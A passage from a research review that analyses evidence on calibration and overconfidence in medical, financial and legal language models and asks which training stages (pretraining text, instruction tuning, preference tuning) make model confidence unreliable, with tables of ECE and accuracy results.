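| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 was only slightly overconfident on average, yet it failed to identify 44% of the unanswerable questions. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1 nano. But its average confidence in wrong answers was still high.

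GPT-5.5 recognised missing answers 49 points more often than GPT-4.1 nano did, though both are general models. The result therefore isn't evidence about the effects of raw medical text or domain tuning, but it does show how much general models can differ. If a study compares an older medical model with a newer general one, a difference of that size could easily hide any effect of medical training.

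### Medical models and invented content

The broadest comparison of medical and general models, *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), has this problem. It studied hallucination, the production of false or unsupported content as if it were fact. In the latest version of the paper, the median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for seven general models and 51.3% for four medical ones. The figures for MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

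The questions came from Med-HALT, a set of seven tests. Three test reasoning by asking the model to judge whether a suggested answer is correct, recognise when no option is right, or spot nonsensical questions. The other four ask for bibliographic details, such as the title of the paper with a given PubMed number. Hardly any model could have memorised these details for millions of papers, so the honest reply is usually "I don't know".

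The benchmark's own score, which Kim and colleagues used in an earlier version, gives no credit for declining to answer. A right answer earns 1 point and anything else loses 0.25, so a model that declines loses as much as one that invents a title. Even if declining lost no points, guessing blindly among four options would still score better, at 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.06 points on average. A high score therefore requires knowing the answers or recognising trick questions, but not admitting ignorance in general.

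The medical models in the earlier version were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, all descended from Meta's LLaMA family. PMC-LLaMA was trained on research papers, while MedAlpaca and AlphaCare were trained mainly on medical questions and answers, so the medical group mixes training on raw text with domain tuning. Kim and colleagues reported hallucination rates of around 60% for PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca. The general models included OpenAI's o1-preview, o3-mini and GPT-4o, several Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. They were newer and had very different post-training, and several were built to reason before answering.

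The 25-point difference between the medians is therefore useful to a hospital choosing a model, but it can't show that medical training makes models invent more. MedGemma, for example, outscored Gemma 3 of the same size on the HIV questions of Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues. It could do badly compared with the best general models and still be better than the model it was adapted from.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports overall hallucination rates for three medical models trained chiefly on raw text: 45% for BioMistral, 56% for Meditron-7B and 57% for PMC-LLaMA. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 21%, but none of the three was built from that model. "Hallucination" here seems to mean little more than a wrong answer. On MedQA, the rates for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA were 74% and 75%, about what guessing among four options would produce. On a set of artificially generated questions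 about research abstracts, all four models were below 8%. Because the rates vary so much between tests, they probably reflect exam accuracy more than a tendency to make things up.

Detecting false answers written by someone else is a slightly different skill from admitting ignorance. In *MedHallu* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues built 10,000 question-answer pairs from PubMedQA, systematically generated false answers, and asked models to identify them. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the medically tuned UltraMedical, among others. When the prompt supplied the relevant medical knowledge, general models could outperform medically tuned ones. This suggests that any advantage a medically tuned model has comes from the medical knowledge it remembers.

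Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure". This option and the supplied knowledge together raised precision and F1 by up to 38%. Precision here is the share of answers flagged as false that were false. Answering "not sure" at random would leave precision roughly unchanged, so a rise due to that option suggests that models chose it more often on cases they would have got wrong. This would mean they had some usable sense of their own uncertainty, which they could not express when given only two choices.

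### Financial questions with a fact removed

In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when a financial question is missing information needed to answer it. They started with 1,178 questions in the style of professional exams, in English for investment analysts and in Chinese for accountants. From these they made 842 revised questions by removing a necessary fact, such as the applicable accounting standard, the valuation method or the outlook for interest rates. Two annotators checked that each revised question still made sense but no longer had a single justified answer.

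One revised question asks what an auditor must do after discovering fraud, without saying which auditing standard applies. In English, GPT-5.1-mini chose two of the four options and stated 85% confidence. In Chinese it chose all four, with 91% confidence. It didn't mention the missing standard in either language.

The table gives accuracy for some of the 15 models. The last three rows are financial models, and the rest are general.

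| Model | English, original | English, revised | Chinese, original | Chinese, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.6% | 89.0% | 80.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% | 89.6% | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.4% | 88.8% | 76.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 89.1% | 10.5% | 84.6% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 58.5% | 84.7% | 11.2% | 69.1% |
| Fin-R1-7B | 54.1% | 83.7% | 7.6% | 73.1% |
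| DISC-FinLLM-13B | 13.1% | 19.9% | 4.6% | 19.4% |

General models led on the original questions, but financial models achieved about a fifth of the best scores across question types and topics on the revised ones. These scores aren't evidence of caution, because Dai and colleagues kept a reference answer for each revised question and counted a reply as correct if it matched. A model that refused to answer because a fact was missing would have scored zero. As they acknowledge in an appendix, accuracy on these questions depends on whether a model's unstated assumptions happen to agree with the answer key.

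Some of the top scores also come from very few questions. XuanYuan3, Fin-R1 and a third financial model, CFGPT2, all got 100% on revised English questions that required complex calculation, but the published percentages imply that the financial models were given only four such questions. They also got 100% on portfolio management, which apparently had three questions.

Oddly, nearly every score in the table rises when a necessary fact is removed. This may be partly because some of the revised questions can still be answered. A student who knew the subject could answer two of the published examples. One asks what extra piece of information someone would need to calculate a consumption tax, and the other asks at what level a partnership with pass-through taxation pays tax.

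Financial training doesn't explain the very low Chinese scores on original questions either. The seven models that Dai and colleagues ran on their own machines scored between 3% and 14%, including two general models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The seven they reached through online services scored between 69% and 81%. A difference in how the researchers ran or scored the two groups would explain this better than a gap in knowledge. So Fin-R1's gain of 66 points between the original and revised Chinese questions is not evidence that it copes well with missing information.

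### Choosing "none of the above" and giving the reason

Dai and colleagues then replaced the reference answer in the revised questions with "none of the above". General models did much worse. GPT-5.1-mini fell from 89.0% to 68.2% in English and from 68.5% to 30.6% in Chinese. On a question about a fall in bond yields, it wrote "I can't answer this question" but then picked 20 basis points. But Fin-R1 scored 84.5% in English, about the same as before.

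This version still doesn't separate caution from a habit of picking the last option, because "none of the above" is always correct and a model that picked the last option every time would score 100%. It also may not have been a separate test for every model. The two GPT-OSS models and the financial model DianJin-R1 have scores identical to their revised scores, to two decimal places, in both languages. If the same runs appear under both names, some models' "revised" scores would already measure how often they chose "none of the above".

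A better measure is whether the model's explanation named the fact that was missing. Dai and colleagues report this for eight models. These are the English results:

| Model | Kind | Chose "none of the above" | Named the missing fact | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1-7B | Financial | 84.5% | 42.5% | 93.8% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | Financial | 88.3% | 29.2% | 93.7% |
| CFGPT2-7B | Financial | 75.2% | 8.5% | 82.6% |
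| XuanYuan3-70B | Financial | 84.7% | 8.4% | 92.9% |
| DISC-FinLLM-13B | Financial | 12.3% | 2.3% | 24.2% |
| FinGPT-7B | Financial | 3.5% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 89.1% | 20.7% | 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 86.6% | 12.3% | 90.7% |

Fin-R1 gave the right reason for about half of its correct choices, compared with a tenth for XuanYuan3. In Chinese, Fin-R1 identified the missing fact in 41.1% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 1.1%. This is the best evidence in the study that a financial model can identify missing information. It is also surprising, because Fin-R1 did worse than its base model at finding errors in financial documents in the tests by He and colleagues.

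Fin-R1's stated confidence didn't reflect this ability very well. Dai and colleagues call its judgment well calibrated because its mean confidence of 94% is near the 85% of questions on which it made the right choice. But it could explain that choice on 42.5% of questions, and by that measure its confidence was more than 50 points too high.

The weakest financial models have low scores because they fail to answer, and a model that can't give a definite answer may seem cautious. FinGPT often produced fragments such as "pass_through", or sentiment labels such as "positive", which suit the tasks it was trained on. DISC-FinLLM, whose developers tuned it for conversations with clients, reported only 24% confidence in English but named the missing fact in just 2% of cases.

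RealFin provides evidence mainly about domain tuning. Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 both had reinforcement learning on financial problems, and CFGPT2 had further pretraining on financial text as well as tuning. But Dai and colleagues did not test the models these three were built from. They credit Fin-R1's success to its reinforcement learning. This is possible, but DianJin-R1 did less well despite similar training and more than four times as many parameters. Testing Qwen2.5-7B, the model Fin-R1 was built from, on the same questions would show whether Fin-R1 gained the ability in tuning or started with it.

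### Invented amounts in financial summaries

A matched comparison has tested another form of restraint, leaving out numbers that a document doesn't contain. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial requests and answers, derived from texts such as earnings summaries. They tuned a second version further on 500 financial questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. They had the parent and both tuned models summarise 240 texts, 80 of them excerpts from American companies' annual reports.

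The parent model included an invented sum of money, such as "USD 1.3 billion", in 5.4% of summaries. The first tuned model did so in 82.5% and the second in 90.8%, although the abstract gives 98% for the second. When the text contained no absolute amounts, the parent model invented one in 0.8% of cases and the tuned models in 90% to 100%.

The tuned models often inserted the same amounts into unrelated summaries. Some phrases, including "USD 3.3 billion" and an operating cash flow of "USD 1011 million", appeared in as many as 37% to 50% of outputs. Li and Liu call this template injection. The models seem to have learned that a financial summary contains certain kinds of figures, and to have inserted memorised ones when the document contained none.

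Training on arithmetic went with more invented amounts, though it might have been expected to help. Since the second model also had more training data, Li and Liu trained a third on 3,500 examples of the first kind only. It invented amounts in 64.6% of summaries, a lower share than either of the others. They conclude that the kind of data matters more than the quantity. However, the third model often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented figures and weakens the comparison a little.

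This is clear evidence that domain tuning can make a model assert things it has no grounds for. It doesn't show the effect of raw financial text, since all the training examples were requests with answers. It is also not certain that finance was the cause. Li and Liu had no comparison model tuned on a thousand summaries of, say, football matches, and such a model might have learned to invent scores in the same way. The parent model was already an assistant, so a small and repetitive set of examples may have weakened its tendency to keep to the document. That would be a problem with narrow tuning in general, which developers might avoid by using larger and more varied data.

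The result also differs from what we would see if a calibrated model only worded its answers too firmly. If the same amount appears in up to half of a model's summaries of unrelated documents, the model is probably giving that amount far too high a probability. However, Li and Liu's main results count invented figures rather than measure the probabilities behind them.

### Misleading sources in law

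In law, the closest study is *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models resist false information in the documents they receive. The paper refers to "legal LLMs" and "medical LLMs", but it uses the same general models for both subjects: Gemini 2.5 Flash, two Qwen-3 models, Mistral-3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and the two GPT-OSS models. None was adapted to law or medicine, so the study can't show the effect of training on raw domain text or of domain tuning.

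The legal questions were 1,127 multiple-choice items, generated by a language model, about how one piece of European Union legislation affects another, such as by repealing it or extending its validity. The medical questions came from MedQA. The models answered first without any documents, then with relevant ones, and then with documents that another model had altered to suggest a wrong answer without stating it. For example, an altered legal text might give a different date of entry into force or a wider jurisdiction, and an altered medical text might change a test result. The instructions allowed the models to disregard anything that seemed misleading.

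This third measure, which Molfetta and colleagues call "knowledge confidence", is how far false documents mislead a model, not an answer probability or a stated confidence. They found that models reliably benefited from accurate sources in medicine, but in law struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones. Larger models were more likely to rely on the false sources, and the researchers link this to those models' greater readiness to follow instructions.

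They attribute the difference between the subjects to excessive deference to legal authority. It could also arise because the models learned much more about medicine than about European legislation. A model that has learned the signs of heart failure can detect when a passage gets them wrong. But if it never learned when a regulation took effect, it has nothing to check the document's date against, so relying on the document is sensible.

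Models adapted to law could help decide between these readings. If missing knowledge is the problem, further training on European legislation should make a model harder to mislead about that legislation. SaulLM-54B and its matched copy of Mixtral would be a convenient first pair to test.

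## At which stage of training does overconfidence appear?

In general-purpose models, answer probabilities become overconfident mostly after pretraining, when developers tune the model into an assistant. Studies disagree about how much of this comes from instruction tuning and how much from preference tuning. Stated confidence is poorly calibrated even before tuning. The evidence comes from models that share their pretraining text but differ in later training. Domain-adapted models allow the reverse comparison, where the pretraining text differs and the later training is the same. One study did vary the pretraining text, and it gives the best support for the idea that this text causes overconfidence.

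### Base models before any tuning

Nakkiran and colleagues theorized that next-token training produces calibrated answers. They tested this on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase or in a full sentence, and for mathematics they also answered after writing out their reasoning. The tests covered over 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. As before, confidence was the share of 50 sampled answers that had the most common meaning.

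Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Their calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, and a base model that got few questions right also had low confidence in its answers. The tuned versions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

Written reasoning also worsened the calibration of base models, but it made them underconfident. On grade-school mathematics, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but enough samples gave other answers to keep its share well below 100%. This is consistent with the theory, under which a model should be calibrated only when it can predict its own answer before it starts writing. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's spread of answers from the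 question alone. The models were well calibrated where the add-ons predicted this spread well. The add-ons predicted it poorly for written reasoning, and for the smallest model when that model answered in sentences.

These results suggest that pretraining text doesn't generally make answer probabilities overconfident. They don't rule out that effect on professional questions, because the tests didn't specifically cover medicine or law, and a model calibrated on trivia could still be overconfident about contract law.

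### One Mistral model at three stages

A finished assistant has usually gone through several kinds of tuning, so comparing it with its base model can't show which kind caused the overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The last two are Zephyr models. All three have the same pretraining, so the pretraining text can't explain a difference between them.

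The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, because instruction tuning keeps log loss, while DPO replaces it with an objective that rewards widening the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. If judges have compared each pair of answers only once, a wider lead always lowers the loss. Nothing in the objective stops the lead from growing once it matches the chance that the answer is right.

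The DPO version also had more training than the others, on new examples. A version given the same amount of extra instruction tuning instead of DPO would have shown whether the objective or the extra data was responsible. The results come from a single family of models, and instruction tuning looks less favourable in another family.

### OLMo 2 after each stage of tuning

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used trivia questions from TriviaQA to test the versions of OLMo 2 7B that its developers released after each stage of tuning. The paper calculated the answer probability as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and also asked the models to state the probability that the answer was right. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

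| Measure of confidence | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 16.3 | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| Stated confidence | 30.0 | 22.7 | 20.5 |

The calibration of answer probabilities got worse at each stage, but most of the final error was already there after instruction tuning. DPO added 3.3 points and reinforcement learning added 1.6. In the Mistral family, DPO seems to have caused most of the error. The two studies may disagree because they measured confidence differently or because the developers used different tuning data.

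Stated confidence improved by 9.5 points over the same stages. Tan and colleagues attribute its poor early results to the method's heavy reliance on following instructions. In this model, preference tuning harmed the calibration of answer probabilities but not of the confidence numbers it gives users.

Tan and colleagues also found that the base versions of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were better calibrated than the tuned ones. In a further test, they gave the finished assistant's answers to its base model and recorded the probabilities that the base model assigned to them. Both models were then scoring the same answers, so accuracy was identical and any difference in ECE had to come from confidence. These are the results for OLMo 2 on five question sets:

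| Question set | ECE with the assistant's probabilities | ECE with the base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21.2 | 2.7 |
| Natural Questions | 44.0 | 23.0 |
| WebQuestions | 36.4 | 15.9 |
| SQuAD | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 24.7 | 4.7 |

The base model's probabilities were far better calibrated on every set, but on three of the five they were still off by 16 to 23 points. This is probably because confidence was measured by averaging token probabilities, though the base model may already have been overconfident on those questions, as the pretraining-data explanation holds. Suppose a model gives the first token of a name a probability of 0.30 and the second, given the first, 0.98. The average is 0.64, but the model would produce the whole name only 29% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues, who sampled whole answers, found base models calibrated even on SimpleQA,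 a set of factual questions chosen to be hard.

Instruction tuning for a particular task doesn't always make confidence less useful. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports on six models tuned for translation, question answering or mathematics, with 12 measures of confidence. Of the 216 combinations, 112 got worse and 104 got better. Of the significant changes, 43 were for the worse and 47 for the better. The score reflects how well confidence separates good outputs from bad ones. It wouldn't change if tuning raised every confidence by the same amount, so overconfidence could still have risen overall. Confidence also depended on how closely an output resembled the tuning data, independently of its quality. A medical model tuned on exam answers might therefore be more confident in an answer merely because it reads like an exam answer.

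### Separating tuning from the chat format

An assistant usually receives questions in a chat format that its base model has never used, so a difference between the two could come from the format rather than the tuning. To separate these effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six base models on MMLU questions with a plain prompt, and tested the tuned versions with both the same plain prompt and the chat format. They measured confidence using the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters.

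| Model | Base, plain prompt (ECE) | Tuned, plain prompt (ECE) | Tuned, chat format (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Tuning added an average of 13.1 points to overconfidence, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the format, so the models hadn't become overconfident by forgetting answers. The effect of tuning ranged from 2 points for the larger Llama to 32 for the smaller Gemma, which suggests that it depends on how each developer tunes. The tuned models were released assistants that had been through all of their post-training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from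 that of preference tuning.

The researchers then asked the models directly for their confidence, presenting each of the four options in turn as the answer and asking for the percentage chance that it was correct. The average ECE was 39 points for the base models, 55 for the tuned models with a plain prompt and 61 in chat format. Stated confidence was therefore poorly calibrated before tuning and got worse with tuning. These errors aren't comparable with those in the table, because three of every four options are wrong, so a model that gives "80%" whichever option it is shown gets a very large error.

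In the chat format, a model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then measured the model's confidence in it. Confidence was higher for the assistant's answer by an average of 16 points when they measured the probability of the model calling the answer true, 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

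The "up to 26%" in the paper's abstract is this last average over six models, not the largest single result. On the verbal scale, the difference was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46 points for Qwen3 30B. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference ranged from 8 to 22 points, depending on the method.

The researchers wrote each of the four options into the assistant's turn, including options the model would have rejected. The four confidences for one question should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

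A professional tone learned from text doesn't easily explain this, because the model, the question and the answer are the same in both cases. Pretraining text could still contribute in another way, since people in written conversations tend to stand by what they have just said. Testing base models on transcripts arranged in the same two ways would help show whether it does.

### Changing the pretraining text

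The strongest evidence for the pretraining-data explanation comes from *The Magic Correlations*, in which Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on nine mixtures of text. The mixtures combined three collections of web pages with three proportions of web pages, code and reference material such as Wikipedia. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on each mixture, then instruction-tuned every model on the same data. Before and after tuning, they measured the models' accuracy on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks and the average probability the models assigned to their chosen answers.

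The pretraining data affected how well confidence tracked accuracy. In the 240-million-parameter models, replacing RefinedWeb, a lightly filtered web collection, with FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational content, raised accuracy by 5 points on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. But the correlation between accuracy and confidence across those tests fell from 0.68 to −0.12.

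The general pattern also held after instruction tuning. Across science benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and confidence was about 0.8 both before and after tuning. It was about −0.1 for commonsense questions and about −0.2 for tests of word and sentence meaning, and tuning changed these little. Fan and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can't easily overwrite the effects of pretraining data.

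Unlike ECE, this correlation compares whole benchmarks. It measures whether a model is more confident on those where it is more accurate. Suppose a model scores 40%, 60% and 80% on three science tests, with average confidence of 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is 1, even though the model is overconfident by 30, 20 and 10 points. The correlation can also be negative when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones within each benchmark, so a negative value does not establish Fan and colleagues' suggestion that models are more confident when they answer wrongly.

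The result for educational text is fragile. The category has only four tests, one with 56 questions, so each correlation is calculated from four data points. The RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu mixtures also used different collections of code, so the web pages weren't the only change. The effect reversed in models with 1 billion parameters, where educational text lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and raised the correlation by 0.16.

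The pattern also lasted less well in the larger models. For each benchmark, Fan and colleagues checked whether the mixtures that produced the most confident models before tuning still did so afterwards. The average correlation was 0.66 for the smaller models and 0.41 for the larger ones. On commonsense benchmarks, the figures were 0.87 and 0.40. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the pattern to last better in models with 7 or 70 billion parameters.

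The experiment did not include preference tuning, the stage that did the most harm in the Mistral family, or compare confidently worded text with hedged text. It therefore supports the broad claim that training text affects confidence, but provides little evidence about whether models adopt the tone of doctors or lawyers.

### Comparing the sizes of the effects

Few of these results can be compared with the changes seen after domain training. The Mistral experiment used sampled answers, the OLMo 2 figures come from averaged token probabilities, and other results are correlations, which can't be converted into percentage points. The results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are the most comparable to those for BioMistral and its parent model, since both studies calculated ECE from the probabilities of option letters.

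| What changed | Tests | Change in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw medical text added to an assistant (BioMistral) | Ten medical question sets, in seven languages | −3.3 to +1.6 |
| General post-training, plain prompt | MMLU, six models | +2.2 to +32.2 |
| Chat format | MMLU, six models | +0.2 to +4.9 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, which could have made the comparison invalid, but their published figures almost certainly refer only to the chosen answer. In chat format, Gemma 3 4B was 58% accurate and had a Brier score, the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, of 0.416. Averaging over all four options couldn't give more than about 0.36 at that accuracy. If only the chosen answer were scored, a model that was certain of every answer would score 0.42.

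In these results, turning a base model into an assistant usually changes calibration far more than training an assistant on extra medical text. But BioMistral was built from an assistant, so the comparison doesn't show how training on the same papers would have affected a base model.

Tuning on medical questions and answers can change overconfidence as much as general post-training does. In the five pairs tested by Alkaeed and colleagues where the general model is probably the medical model's parent, changes in the overconfidence gap ranged from a 32-point reduction to a 6-point increase. This gap is a different measure from ECE, but the two agree when a model is overconfident at every level of confidence.

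All of this evidence on training stages comes from models whose developers release the base version. There is little data for comparing stages in the leading commercial models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration results and documented how RLHF affected them.

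### How text and tuning could both matter

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to if text determines which answers a model favours, and tuning determines how strongly it favours them. Suppose two base models, trained on different text, face the same kind of four-option question. One gives the options 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the other 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and both are calibrated. Tuning might then sharpen these probabilities, for example by squaring each one and rescaling them to add up to 100%:

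new probability of option i = pᵢ² / Σⱼ pⱼ²

Tuning raises the probability of each model's favourite answer, from 60% to 86% in the first model and from 40% to 53% in the second. The models still choose the same answers, so their accuracy stays at 60% and 40%, and both are now overconfident. The first model is still more confident and more accurate than the second. Fan and colleagues' correlations would reflect this difference but not the overconfidence that tuning added, which the ECE would measure.

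Preference tuning could sharpen probabilities in at least two ways. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which the reward models used for RLHF scored confident answers higher whether or not they were right. They also cite work on "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates probability on the preferred answer at the expense of others that might be correct.

Tan and colleagues' results fit the idea of sharpening fairly well. Fitting a temperature reduced the OLMo 2 assistant's ECE on TriviaQA from 21.2 to 2.9 points. They also trained one linear layer, without using any correct answers, to convert the assistant's final internal state into that of its base model. Probabilities calculated from the converted state had an ECE of 3.1 points. So the assistant still contained most of the information needed for calibrated confidence.

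A single change in sharpness can't be the whole explanation, though. For Llama 3.1, temperatures fitted on one question set gave an ECE about 9 points worse, on average, when used on another. Sharpening also doesn't explain why a model assigns higher confidence to an answer in its own turn than in the user's. It applies only to answer probabilities, not to stated confidence, which was already far from accurate in the base models.

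On this view, extra medical papers would mainly change which answers a model ranks highest and how evenly it spreads probability among them. Later tuning could sharpen or flatten those probabilities. UltraMedical's overconfidence would be consistent with this, since its developers used preference tuning as well as medical instructions, but so would a medical model that became less confident than its parent. A developer could test the idea by fitting temperatures to a base model and its medically trained version, before and after identical tuning. If tuning sharpens the probabilities, the two models should need similar temperatures before it and higher ones after it.
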